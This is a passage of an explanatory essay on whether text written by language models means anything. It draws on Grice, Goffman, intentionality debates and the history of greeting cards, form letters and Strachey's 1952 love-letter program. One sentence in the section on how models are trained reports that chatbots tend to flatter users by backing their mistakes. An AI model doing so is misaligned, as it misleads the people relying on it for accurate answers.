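# Does AI-generated text mean anything when no human wrote it?

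## What it means for a text to mean something

Language models are computer programs that generate text. People use them to write emails, essays, code and condolence notes whose wording no person composed. Philosophers, linguists and literary critics disagree about whether such text has a meaning, whether anyone means anything by it, and what it is worth to the person who receives it. The disagreement is older than language models, and part of the difficulty is that the verb "to mean" has several senses.

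### One line in five settings

Take the line "Thinking of you today. Happy birthday." It could reach someone in any of these ways:

- A friend writes it by hand on a sheet of paper.
- It comes printed in a shop-bought card, and the friend signs underneath.
- A chatbot drafts it at the friend's request, and the friend signs it and sends it.
- A software agent with access to the friend's calendar and email composes it and sends it. Nobody supervises the agent, and nobody looked at this message.
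- Wind and water leave marks in the sand that happen to have the shape of the letters.

An English speaker will understand much the same thing each time, that somebody is thinking of the reader today and wishes him a happy birthday. This is the sentence meaning, the content a sentence has by the conventions of its language and the context it occurs in. The context determines that "you" is the person the sender is addressing, "today" is the day of sending, and the unstated subject of "thinking" is the sender. These are easy to fill in for the handwritten note. For the agent's message, it is unclear who the unstated subject is, since the friend may be asleep and thinking of nobody. The words in the sand have no sender, addressee or date, and one might deny that they are a sentence at all, as literary critics have done in a long dispute about a poem left on a beach by waves.

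Speaker meaning is what a speaker or writer intends to communicate by using a sentence. It can differ from sentence meaning, as when someone sends a birthday wish bitterly during a quarrel. It can also stay the same when the words come from a different source. A friend can wish someone a happy birthday with the same sincerity whether she writes the message herself or signs a shop-bought card.

How much the message matters to the recipient depends on other things, such as whether the friend remembered the date herself, how much trouble she took, and whether twenty other people got the same line. Someone might keep the handwritten note for years and throw away the card without doubting that the friend meant both. A walker who finds the letters in the sand on her own birthday may be delighted, even though nobody has wished her anything.

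### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

The best-known account of speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two senses of "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice called the first sense natural and the second nonnatural, and he wanted to explain the second.

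Regular association does not explain it. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are going to a dance, and anyone who sees the coat will expect a dance, yet putting on the coat is not a way of telling people about the dance. Grice's answer was that telling takes an intention of a special kind. In his analysis a speaker means something by an utterance (which may be a gesture or a drawing as well as words) if she intends:

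1. that the utterance should lead her audience to believe something;
2. that the audience should recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition should be part of what leads the audience to the belief.

Philosophers call this a communicative intention: an intention to affect an audience's beliefs or attitudes by getting the audience to recognise that very intention.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car meets all of these conditions. She wants the other driver to believe that his lights are off, and she wants him to see that she wants this. She also relies on him to reason that she would hardly be trying to convince him unless it were true. She means that his lights are off, without using any words.

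In Grice's view, a man who shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X doesn't mean anything by it, even if he openly wants Mr X to draw the conclusion. The photograph would have had much the same effect if Mr X had found it in his room by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises the man's purpose. If the man draws the scene instead, he does mean something by the drawing, because Mr X has no reason to believe it unless he takes the man to be informing him and not just doodling. The requirement that the audience should recognise the intention also rules out secret manipulation. Someone who leaves another person's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to form a belief and, above all, not to see why the handkerchief is there.

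Grice added that recognising the speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. Suppose a man blushes automatically whenever he recognises a certain grunt as a signal that someone wants him to blush. Grice did not think the grunt means anything, because the man cannot control whether he blushes.

A printed birthday line works like the drawing. By itself it is not evidence of anything about the friend. It affects the recipient because he thinks she is using it to wish him well, and he thinks so because she signed it. Grice's conditions do not require a speaker to have composed her words, so the signed card meets them, and so does the chatbot's draft if the friend knows its contents and sends it to wish him well. The conditions do not require much deliberation either. Grice thought that people rarely plan explicitly what to convey, and that we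 take them to intend what their words normally convey unless we have good reason to think otherwise. A friend who skims the draft and taps "send" therefore still means it. But she has no intentions about the agent's message, so if it has a speaker meaning, the intention would have to come from the software.

In 1968 Grice revised the first condition so that, with statements, the speaker wants the audience to think that *she* believes something, whether or not the audience comes to believe it too. The earlier version has difficulty with a person who asks for an acquaintance's name and hears "Rose". The speaker's intention plays no part in convincing her, because the name jogs her memory. The revision also suits birthday greetings better, since the recipient already knows that it is his birthday and the friend wants him to gather something about her.

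Stephen Schiffer, an American philosopher, found another gap in 1972. Alice wants Bob out of the room and sings raucously. She intends him to leave because he sees that she wants him gone, but she also intends him to think that she is relying on the noise alone. Schiffer denied that Alice means that Bob should leave, and concluded that all the intentions involved in meaning something must be out in the open. A friend who hides the chatbot's part in her message still meets this requirement, because she hides where the words came from, not the wish she intends the recipient to recognise. The recipient may still object to the concealment for other reasons.

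### From what speakers mean to what sentences mean

Grice was sympathetic to the idea, which he admitted was controversial, that the general meaning of a sentence has to be explained by what people mean when they use it on particular occasions. As a first attempt, he proposed that to say what a sentence means is to say what people intend to bring about with it, though he left vague which people. On this proposal, "Happy birthday" is a greeting in English because English speakers regularly use it to greet.

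Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, describes the programme as a two-step reduction, which explains what an expression means in a community by what its speakers mean or would mean by it, and then explains that by their intentions. Critics object that people also use language silently in thought, with no audience to affect, and that speakers in ordinary conversation often lack the elaborate intentions the analysis requires. Grice himself may not have wanted the full reduction for long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only his 1957 paper suggests it, and tentatively. His 1968 account still explains sentence meaning through patterns in speaker meaning, but it describes those patterns using notions, such as that of a proposition, that already involve meaning.

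English sentences may owe their meanings to what generations of people have intended by them, but it does not follow that every occurrence of a sentence needs a person who intends something by it. Grice came close to requiring one. He wrote that an utterance meant something, on a given occasion, roughly when somebody meant something by it. But he immediately noticed that traffic lights do not fit. He thought the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, yet it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

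Like a traffic light, the unsupervised agent was built and started by people who then left it alone. But engineers decided in advance what red would stand for and when it would come on, whereas nobody decided that the agent would send this line. Grice's analysis does not settle such a case. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, trace much of the current scepticism about chatbot sentences to views like Grice's. Whether words need a speaker's intention to have a meaning became a dispute of its own in 2025 and 2026.

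### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Speaks gives some examples: a name is about the person who bears it, the lines on a map are about streets, the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank, and a belief about the weather in South Bend is about South Bend. The word has little to do with intending, since a fuel gauge is about the petrol but intends nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention is one of many mental states that are about something, along with beliefs, hopes and hatreds.

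Many philosophers explain how a gauge or a map can be about anything by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A map has derived intentionality, which means it is about the streets because people made it, or use it, to represent them. Original intentionality does not come from another source in this way, and on the usual view only minds have it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, applied the distinction to machines. He thought it was natural for people to say that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, because we extend our own purposes to our tools, but that this way of talking proved nothing about doors.

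Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a case much closer to a chatbot. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. If we load its contents into a computer and turn its index into a system that answers typed questions, naive users may feel they are communicating with someone. On this line of thought, the system is still a tool, and any aboutness it has is a by-product of how people use it.

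Dennett laid out this reasoning to resist its conclusion. He imagined a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and dimensions. If the new owners chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, the internal state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle and Jerry Fodor would agree about the machine but insist that there is a further fact about what people really think, however anyone interprets them. Dennett denied this. He held that human beings, though far more sophisticated than the vending machine, get their intentionality in the same way. If he is right, nobody can dismiss a computer's output as meaningless merely by calling its intentionality derived.

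A simpler reason not to use "derived" as a criticism of written messages is that the friend's handwritten note has only derived intentionality too, since ink on paper is not about anything until somebody writes or reads it. The question is where the aboutness comes from. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, a book's sentences get theirs from the states of mind of the author and the reader who interpret them. The friend who signs a chatbot's draft can stand in for the author. For the agent's message, the remaining candidates are the recipient, the people who built the agent, and the many people whose writing the underlying model learned from. If a reader alone were enough, the letters in the sand would be about a birthday as soon as a walker read them. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to find something that the agent's message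 has and the letters in the sand lack.

### Author, principal and animator

So far "speaker" has meant whoever is behind the words, but in several of the five settings that is more than one party. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, distinguished three roles: the author, who chose the sentiments and the words; the principal, whose position the words state and who is committed to them; and the animator, who physically produces them. In most conversation one person fills all three. In an example from Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, a press secretary who reads out a statement is only the animator, while a speechwriter is the author and the head of state is the principal. Goffman had speech in mind, but his roles apply easily to writing too.

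| Setting | Author | Principal | Animator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten note | the friend | the friend | the friend |
| Signed card | a writer at the card company | the friend | the printing press |
| Signed chatbot draft | no person | the friend | the chatbot, then the friend who sends it |
| Unsupervised agent | no person | open to dispute | the agent |
| Marks in sand | nobody | nobody | wind and water |

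Text is unauthored if no person composed its wording, even if a person asked for it or sends it. The chatbot's draft remains unauthored after the friend signs it, because signing makes her its principal but not its author. She may still have done part of what Goffman assigned to the author. If she asked for "something short and warm", she chose the sentiment and left the words to the program. Goffman's definition does not cover this case because it assumes that one person selects both.

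### How a language model produces text

Developers cut a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, fragments that are often parts of words. They feed stretches of it to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole body of text. To generate a reply, a program gives the network the user's request, picks one of the probable next tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text until the reply is finished. Before release, people rate or compare replies, developers build a model of these preferences, and further training adjusts the network's numbers to favour replies that score well. Stone and Stojnić link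 these ratings to chatbots' tendency to flatter, since raters often prefer a reply that backs up their mistake to one that corrects it. No one chooses the words "Thinking of you today", though people did write the greetings from which the network learned the pattern.

### Three questions

Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They ask whether that sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, and leave aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. Someone could consistently answer yes about the sentence and no about Claude. Add a person who copies the sentence into a letter, and there is one more party who may or may not mean something by it. Three questions therefore arise about a message that a language model has written and a person has sent:

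- Do the words have a meaning?
- Does the model mean something by them?
- Does the person who sends them mean something by them?

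## Before computers: greeting cards, form letters and other borrowed words

Long before computers, people were reciting, signing and mailing words that somebody else had composed. In classical Athens a citizen normally had to argue his own case in court, and those who could afford it bought speeches from professionals and learned them by heart. Lysias was among the best known of these speechwriters. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, the conversation gets going when young Phaedrus, who is carrying one of Lysias's compositions under his cloak, reads it aloud to Socrates.

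### Plato's complaint about writing

Later in the dialogue Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth presents his invention, writing, to the Egyptian king Thamus. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and that they will read a great deal without instruction and seem wise when they are mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a figure in a painting looks alive but stays silent if you ask it a question, and that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back. He also says that a text reaches people who have no interest in it, and that it cannot defend itself when someone abuses it and "always needs its father to help it", in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation.

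Few people still object that writing makes us forgetful, though critics have said much the same about later inventions. The objection that a text cannot answer questions has lasted better. Ordinary letters partly meet it, because the reader can write back. A speech bought from Lysias is a harder case, because a hired stranger wrote the words. If an opponent questioned a litigant about his speech, Lysias could not step in, and the litigant had to defend the words as if he had written them. The litigant was what Goffman calls the principal, the person whose position the words state. A good sign that someone is the principal of a text is that we take our questions about it to them.

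Socrates also teases Phaedrus for caring who is speaking. People in the old days, he says, were content to listen to the prophetic oak at Zeus's sanctuary in Dodona, or to a rock, provided it spoke the truth. This is decent advice about statements of fact, since "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true whoever produces it. But nobody can tell whether "I love you" is true without knowing who "I" is, and the same goes for most of the words that people have borrowed for private use.

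### Model letters

Manuals for letter-writers go back to about 1000 AD (Austin, *A Thousand Years Of Model Letter-Writers*, 2007). The early ones were in Latin, for scholars and schools. In 1568 the merchant William Fulwood published one in English for the general public. He later added a preface explaining that it was for the ignorant, since a skilled clerk had little need of a teacher. The *Young Man's Companion* of 1681, for apprentices and artisans, had about thirty model letters, including one for a gentleman who had to beg a gentlewoman's pardon, alongside advice on bee-keeping and medical cures.

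The printer Samuel Richardson, later famous as a novelist, published a collection of 173 letters in 1741. He said he began it after three young women asked him to make up replies to their sweethearts, as Gardner recounts in *Gossip, Flattery, and Flirtation*. Cheaper pamphlets supplied single phrases, such as "Your beauty is the pole star of my Soul". Gardner points out that a suitor would have to explain himself if a rival had copied the same line to the same woman. Both men could mean the compliment, and the words would be just as flattering, but the woman would no longer believe that her suitor had come up with them for her.

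It is unclear how many people copied whole letters. Austin says the evidence is hard to find, and infers a market mainly from the number of manuals. In 1792 the shoemaker Thomas Clift asked his sister for the family's manual so that he could write to their younger brother, but there is no sign that he used any of its letters. Another brother, John, almost certainly did base a letter of advice on a model. Stock phrases are easier to trace. Versions of "hoping that you are in good health as this leaves me at present" appear in a letter in Chaucer's *Troilus and Criseyde* and in the Clifts' correspondence. Nicholas Breton was already making fun of the formula in 1602, and a relative of Austin's by marriage, born in 1934, was still using it a few years before Austin wrote.

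The mockers felt that such letters lacked the voice of a particular person. Thomas Jefferson wrote, "Do not write me studied letters, but ramble as you please." Samuel Johnson thought that a man's soul lay naked in his letters, which could hardly be true of letters copied from a book. Even the writers of the manuals came to agree. *Social dimensions of layout in eighteenth-century letters and letter-writing manuals* quotes the manuals' advice to avoid "these pretended Ornaments" of the older style. The worry has lasted, and so have the manuals. One from 1998 still has a letter proposing marriage, though it recommends asking in person. Some formulas are now so familiar that nobody objects to them. For example, "Dear Sir" no longer implies any affection.

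### Telegrams and form letters

Telegraph companies charged by the word, which led to a clipped prose that people began to complain about in the nineteenth century as "telegraphese". Greetings could avoid this style because telegraph services offered ready-made ones. In India the customer picked a phrase from a numbered list, the clerk transmitted only the number, and the receiving office wrote the greeting out in full. In the Second World War, Allied soldiers could cable home a few phrases from a similar list at a flat rate.

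A sender like this composes nothing and never sees the sheet that the recipient reads. If a transmission error changes the number, a woman might get congratulations on her wedding when it is her birthday. She reads a well-formed sentence about a wedding, but the sender meant to wish her a happy birthday, and she will probably work that out. Sentence meaning and speaker meaning differ because of one wrong digit, though the sender has not been sarcastic or careless. The complaint about clipped prose mostly went away with the medium. Britain ended its inland telegrams in 1982, Western Union followed in 2006 and India in 2013.

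According to Garfield's *To the Letter*, well-to-do Victorians expected the cheap postage of 1840 to degrade the art of letter writing, and "the Penny Post killed it" was already a cliché when the critic George Saintsbury repeated it. In January 1919 the *Yale Review* reported that the art was lost, and that some people blamed the telephone and the typewriter. Typing removed the handwriting, the part of a letter that nobody else could have supplied. Duplicating machines then let an office send one text to thousands of people, with a gap for the name. Business correspondents soon stopped minding, but many people still expect a letter of condolence to be handwritten.

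Some forms carried private news too. In the First World War, the British army issued its soldiers a postcard of printed sentences, such as "I am quite well" and "I have been admitted into hospital". The soldier crossed out whatever did not apply, then signed and dated the card. The army warned that it would destroy the card if he added anything else. A soldier who left "I am quite well" in place told his family that he was well, even though he had not written the sentence. They could infer this because he could have crossed the sentence out.

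### The card in Goffman's terms

Printed cards came into general use in the same period. Michelon's *Touching Sentiment* dates the peak of valentine exchange to about 1840 to 1890. Early valentines had layers of lace paper and very few words. The first known Christmas card also dates from the 1840s, when the British civil servant Henry Cole had copies of a painted scene printed for his colleagues, friends and relatives. By the 1920s the trade was offering cards as a replacement for letters, and an American trade association said in 1926 that people no longer had the time to make each letter "an essay in friendliness". J.C. Hall, the founder of Hallmark, saw cards as a voice for "less articulate people", in a passage quoted by The Michigan Daily.

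One of Hallmark's birthday cards for a wife includes the words "I never have been good about telling you 'I love you' enough". The copywriter who wrote that may have been single, and was not confessing anything to anyone. Every customer who reads the card on the rack understands the sentence, but "I" and "you" do not yet refer to anybody. When a husband signs the card and gives it to his wife, the words refer to the two of them, and he is admitting that he has not told her often enough.

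In Goffman's scheme the copywriter is the author and the card, or strictly the press that inked it, is the animator. The husband becomes the principal by choosing the card, signing it and sending it, and each step matters. If he signs it and forgets it in a drawer, he has told his wife nothing. If he posts it unsigned, she learns only that somebody feels this way about her, which is what the sender of an anonymous valentine wants. The Victorians also sent anonymous insults, called "vinegar valentines", which mocked people such as a clerk who dressed above his income. The victim knew that someone meant the insult, whoever had written the verse.

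How someone chooses a card also affects what he can mean by it. *Understanding Authenticity in Commercial Sentiment* (West, 2018) describes a beer commercial in which a young woman reads card after card in a shop while her boyfriend grabs one at a till, hardly looking at it. At dinner his card nearly makes her cry. She can hold him to its words, just as someone who signs a contract without reading it is bound by its terms. He presumably means to mark the occasion, but on Grice's account he cannot mean the particular tender things in the verse, because he doesn't know what they are. Jerry Seinfeld made the same point in a monologue about cards: "I didn't write this, but whatever they wrote, I think the same thing." Someone who had read the card could honestly say he thinks the same thing.

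Goffman saw nothing unusual in borrowing words. He observed that speakers use proverbs to back up what they are saying, briefly calling on "an anonymous authority wider and different from ourselves". Many card buyers seem to want something like this. One told West that speaking off the cuff can be good, but "rehearsed is sometimes a little better".

### What card buyers do

Emily West, a communication scholar, interviewed 50 greeting-card buyers between 2002 and 2005, most of them women and most in the north-eastern United States. She also interviewed 17 people in the industry and spent time at Hallmark's headquarters. The buyers rejected the idea that a card is a short cut. Salma said she usually had about five cards in her hand before she settled on one, and Heather said she might look at twenty. One woman would not buy cards at the drugstore because it was too convenient. Jean kept attractive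 blank cards at home but would have felt bad about using one for a friend's birthday, because she hadn't shopped for it with the friend in mind.

They described a kind of evidence. The recipient can't see into the sender's mind, but she can see that someone went to a shop, chose a card, wrote the address and bought a stamp. Nobody mentioned the price of a card as a measure of feeling. West quotes the media historian John Durham Peters's remark that touch and time are our only guarantees of sincerity. The etiquette columnist Miss Manners has a similar rule: the more emotional a message is, the more cumbersome the means of sending it should be. Electronic cards did badly by this standard. Tina, a homemaker, took trouble over choosing them but still felt guilty about sending them, because the recipient couldn't see the trouble she had taken.

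This is how card buyers explain themselves, and those who pride themselves on choosing carefully also tended to assume that everyone else did. West could not decide whether they were describing what they do or defending themselves against looking like dupes. A study of the cards gives some independent support. Mooney (2005) and a colleague took every tenth birthday card from the racks of fourteen shops in a Louisiana city, 535 cards in all, and analysed the 244 that named a relationship, such as nephew. They coded the words for sentiments and the cards for signs of expense, such as embossing and a well-known maker.

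The words were a poor guide to how close two people were. Effusiveness followed no consistent pattern, and cards between grandparents and grandchildren were the most effusive, ahead of those between spouses. Caring appeared in 83% of the messages and love in 52%, but only 12% mentioned that one person was in the other's thoughts. Decoration was a much better guide. About 44% of the cards between spouses cost more than average, against 5% of those between aunts or uncles and their nieces or nephews. In-laws were an exception, with cards nearly as ornate as those between spouses, though there were only fifteen such cards. The study covers what shops stocked, not what people sent, but it fits what West's buyers said about looking past the wording for signs of how much trouble the sender took.

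Barry Shank, a cultural historian, went through thousands of used cards in a university library. Ohio State University's *Valentine Cards May Be Cliched and Stereotypical, But They Show True Feelings* reports that, apart from signatures, the most common mark he found was an underline beneath some of the printed words. When people added a message, they used much the same language as the card. Shank had expected the printed messages to be bland and the real feelings to be in the handwriting, but he concluded that the senders "really meant what was printed". An underline is good evidence that the sender read the words and wanted them to count, while a bare signature is weaker evidence, since the boyfriend at the till would leave one too. In other archives, West also found that most senders had added little beyond "Dear Mom" and a name.

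### Do cards standardise feeling?

Critics say cards teach people to feel, or at least to express, what the industry finds convenient to print. Pacific Standard's *The Emotional Outsourcing of the Greeting Card* gives West's summary of their case: buyers lose the ability to write, come to believe they need help, and settle for a lazy substitute for a handwritten note. West takes part of this seriously. Two companies controlled about 65% of the American market in 2014. Hallmark's writers follow a principle of "universal specificity", which assumes that emotions are the same everywhere and only the details need adjusting. Many cards for men to give women are about how bad men are at talking about love, and West thinks they reinforce the problem they are meant to solve. Women still bought at least 80% of all cards.

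Buyers reply that a good card expresses something they already felt. Daisy, a clerical worker, described the moment of finding one as "That is me!" Another buyer, Victoria, said that you would never tell someone you see every day that you admire them, but a card lets you do it. A woman who received a card for people who had had a miscarriage felt less alone, since Hallmark would not have made one unless there were many others like her. Customers complain more about not finding a card for their exact situation than about stock sentiments. Ron Kanfi, who publishes humorous cards, pointed out that millions of people say "I love you" every day without having invented it. Although he thought his customers were lazy, he said that giving a card would be cheating only if the giver claimed to have written it.

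Much of the disagreement is about what it takes to be genuine. West contrasts people who want their words to come from inside themselves with people who see a card as a ritual, like a toast, which works because everyone knows how it goes. The first attitude is more common among the better educated, who still buy plenty of cards but tend to choose blank, arty or ironic ones. Jaffe (1999), in *Packaged Sentiments*, locates the difficulty in the card itself, which is partly a gift and partly a commodity. Jaffe argues that people call cards impersonal because they are not pure gifts, and that people turn them into gifts by shopping and choosing.

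Shank's archive is a problem for the critics, because it suggests that people left to themselves write the same clichés. A critic could answer that they learned them from the cards, but people were writing "I hope this finds you well" for centuries before there was a card industry, and the manuals probably collected such phrases as often as they taught them. Card companies may well have narrowed the choice of sentiments, and the charge about men and women seems to me the critics' strongest, but the companies did not invent the habit of using set phrases about love or death.

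### A card from someone who never knew

Gibson (2025), in *More Than a Message*, describes a harder case, in which an executive hears that somebody at work is ill and tells an assistant to send a card. In a more extreme version, the executive never hears about the illness, and a dutiful assistant buys the card and signs it with the executive's name.

The executive who gave the order did very little, but she knew about the illness and wanted the patient to have her sympathy. She is the principal, and the assistant who picked the card did some of the choosing for her. The executive who never knew is the principal in name only. She had no intention towards the patient, so on Grice's account she meant nothing by the card. Her assistant intended the patient to believe that the executive was sorry, but this only works if the patient doesn't notice whose intention it is. That makes it more like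 leaving someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a crime than like telling anyone anything. Even if the assistant feels sympathy for the patient, the card doesn't express it.

The case is less clear if the executive once said, "Whenever anyone is ill, send them a card from me." She then has a general intention that covers the patient, although she has never thought about this patient in particular. A card signed "from everyone at the office" would also be fine if it did come from all of them. Goffman's principal can be a group, because people often speak for a "we". If the executive learns of the card a week later and is glad of it, she can stand behind its sympathy from then on, but she can't make it true that she was thinking of the patient when it arrived.

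Gibson starts from the comedian Mark Steel's account of his treatment for throat cancer. Steel could not recall the exact words of many of the messages he got, only that they came, and he advises that saying anything is better than saying nothing. Gibson grants that a false card might still do some good, and asks whether it can give real comfort. Steel's remark shows why the deception still matters. A patient who cares mostly that a particular person got in touch loses little if a copywriter wrote the words she sent, but he loses what he cared about if the message did not come from her.

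### The "you" of a writer who never met the reader

Plato complained that a text does not know "to whom to speak or not to speak". Form letters and billboards deliberately address the same words to many people. A roadside sign that reads "Jesus loves you" may have thousands of readers a day, and the people who put it up have met almost none of them.

The sentence still has a clear meaning for each driver, because "you" refers to whoever is being addressed. When Maria drives past, it means that Jesus loves Maria, and for the next driver it means that Jesus loves him. It is less obvious that anyone meant this about Maria, since the church that paid for the sign has never heard of her. But the church believes that Jesus loves everyone, and it wants each reader to apply this to himself and to recognise that the sign is there for that purpose. People can have intentions about someone they cannot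 name, as when somebody leaves a note for whoever finds their lost dog. I see no reason to deny that the church means it about Maria.

This works because the claim is supposed to hold for everybody. A bank can likewise write "your payment is due on 1 March" to ten thousand customers because all of them owe a payment that day. But "We were so sorry to hear your news" is true only if someone heard the news, even if the sender has a general policy of being sorry. Goffman noticed that when we choose the capacity in which we speak, we also choose the capacity in which other people listen. The bank writes as a lender and addresses its reader as a borrower. When it adds "we value you as a friend", it claims a relationship that neither side has. The customer understands the sentence but doesn't believe it, even with their first name typed at the top of the letter.

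### The copywriter

The sender of a birthday card doesn't have to write any of its message. But somebody at Hallmark understood the line about not saying "I love you" enough, compared it with other lines, and kept it because of how a wife would take it. The phrases on the telegraph list and the sentences on the soldier's postcard had writers too. Each sender borrowed words from a person who knew what they meant, so none of these cases shows whether the borrowing would have worked as well without that person.

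## 1952 to 2021: computer-written text and the poem left by waves

In 1952 an English programmer, Christopher Strachey, wrote a program that composed love letters. No one chose the sentences in them, whereas a customer who bought a Hallmark card that year was borrowing a sentence that a copywriter had chosen.

### Strachey's love letters

Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow until June 1952, wrote the love-letter program for the Manchester University Computer. Wardrip-Fruin, in *Digital Media Archaeology*, dates it to that summer and thinks it was probably the first experiment in digital literature. The Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry, *'Love Letters' program, 1952*, dates Strachey's surviving notes to late that year because they refer to a September meeting. According to Link's *There Must Be an Angel* (2006), the letters appeared on the computer department's notice board between August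 1953 and May 1954.

Each letter opened with two endearments, such as "Darling Sweetheart", and closed with "Yours", an adverb and the initials M. U. C., for the computer. In between came five sentences, and for each one the program picked one of two patterns at random:

- My (adjective) (noun) (adverb) (verb) your (adjective) (noun).
- You are my (adjective) (noun).

It then filled the blanks at random from lists that Strachey had taken largely from Roget's Thesaurus: 31 adjectives, 29 nouns, 21 adverbs and 25 verbs. In the first pattern it sometimes left out the adjectives and the adverb. When two sentences of the second pattern appeared in a row, it joined them with a colon, because the teleprinter had no comma. One letter includes "My liking yearns for your heart" and "You are my wistful sympathy: my tender liking." The same lists could have produced "My tender heart fondly cherishes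 your dear charm", which a person might conceivably write.

With every blank filled, the first pattern allows 424,305,525 sentences (31 × 29 × 21 × 25 × 31 × 29). The computer printed about one love letter a minute, so it would have taken about 160 years to print them all. Strachey knew what kind of sentence would come out, but he could not have had most of the sentences in mind.

Strachey joked in the magazine *Encounter* in 1954 that there was "very little doubt of the intention of these letters". On Grice's account there was no such intention, because nobody wanted anyone to believe that they were in love. In Goffman's terms the computer was the animator, the sentences had no author, and M. U. C. was the principal only as a joke.

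Strachey may still have meant something by the program. Wardrip-Fruin reads it as a parody of the way people write love letters, partly because Strachey could have done much better. His earlier program for playing draughts looked several moves ahead, whereas the love-letter program took almost no account of what it had already written, so it repeated itself absurdly. Wardrip-Fruin concludes that Strachey designed it to fail, and imagines him and Alan Turing watching the teleprinter for the next jumble of tender words. Both men were gay, and declarations of love, as respectable England understood them, were a natural target. A court had convicted Turing of gross indecency that March, and he was undergoing hormone injections as part of his sentence.

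Strachey's own remarks are less pointed. He said that very little thought had gone into the scheme and called it "a rather simple trick", and the Bodleian's catalogue describes him as having fun while trying out new routines. But a joke doesn't need much thought, and on either reading Strachey made the joke by writing the program and showing people its output. He could mean the joke without meaning what the letters said.

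Strachey also planned a second version, in which each letter would have had a theme, such as "Marry me" or "Tell your mother", and a tone, such as reproachful or grateful. His notes include the line "How can you be so cruel as not to stop seeing that man?" He wrote that line himself, so the second program would have been closer than the first to choosing among messages written by a person.

### Meaning that comes from the designer

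By the 1980s philosophers had a standard account of what computers print. Like a map, it has derived intentionality, which means it is about something only because people give it that meaning. Searle held that this intentionality exists only in the minds of the people who program the computer, use it or interpret its output. John Haugeland, another American philosopher, also distinguished derived from original meaning in a 1985 book on artificial intelligence, and thought the hard question was how anything gets original meaning.

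This works well for programs whose sentences somebody wrote beforehand. When a computer displays "Do you want to save your changes?", a programmer has written the question and decided when it should appear and what will happen if the user clicks "Yes". The programmer doesn't know who the user will be, just as an executive who tells an assistant to send a card to anyone who falls ill doesn't know who will receive one.

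The account also covers simple templates. Suppose a weather program fills in the blanks in "Rain in (place) by (time)" and prints "Rain in Leeds by noon". Nobody wrote that sentence, but the designers decided what each blank stands for and which measurements should produce "Leeds". If the program prints "Leeds" when the rain is heading for York, it is wrong by a standard its designers set.

Philip Nickel, a philosopher of technology, considered more flexible systems in a 2013 paper on artificial speech. He argued that programs that assemble somewhat original messages to suit new circumstances can author those messages and even simulate speaker meaning. It may then be unclear who is responsible for the message, and Nickel proposed that law or convention could assign responsibility to a separate party, as when one person speaks for another by proxy. On this view, a company can be responsible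 for a sentence that nobody in the company thought of.

The standard account does not fit Strachey's letters well. He set no standard by which "My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish" could be right or wrong, and he had no particular thought he wanted the sentence to express. If its meaning had to come from him, it would have none. Yet English speakers can see roughly what it says and why it is strange. The individual words already had meanings in English when Strachey copied them from a thesaurus.

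The German philosopher Max Bense drew a harsher conclusion from similar programs. In 1959 his student Theo Lutz programmed a computer in Stuttgart to combine words from Kafka's novel *The Castle* into sentences such as "NOT EVERY CASTLE IS OLD". Bajohr (2024) explains in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* that Bense divided poetry into natural and artificial. In natural poetry, a person's consciousness connects the words to the world. Artificial poetry comes from carrying out a rule, so any meaning it has is accidental and exists only for a human reader. Bense did not mean this as a criticism, because he wanted to study a text's measurable properties, such as word frequency, and thought a poem without meaning was the purest material for this. Still, Lutz's sentence about castles is true, and a reader can check it.

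### Critics who wanted to leave the author out

In the 1940s two Americans, the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, had argued that a poem should not be judged by its author's intention. Their essay "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) considers whether a line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock" alludes to John Donne. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that asking Eliot would not settle what the line does in the poem. In their view, readers can find an intention in the poem itself if the poet succeeded in putting it there. If he failed, readers may still learn what he intended from his letters and diaries, but that does not make it part of the poem's meaning.

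They still thought a poem needed a poet, and they accepted another scholar's remark that a poem's words come "out of a head, not out of a hat". They denied only that what was in the poet's head settles what the words mean. Strachey's words, however, were chosen more or less at random.

In 1970 Beardsley went further and argued that some texts form without an author's agency and still have a meaning that people can interpret. He gave computer poetry as an example, along with misprints. If a newspaper means to report that a man was full of righteous indignation, and the compositor sets "righteous indigestion", the sentence is now about the man's stomach, though nobody intended that. Beardsley also pointed out that words can change meaning after an author dies. When an eighteenth-century poet gave God a "plastic arm", he meant that it could shape things, but a modern reader would first think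 of the material.

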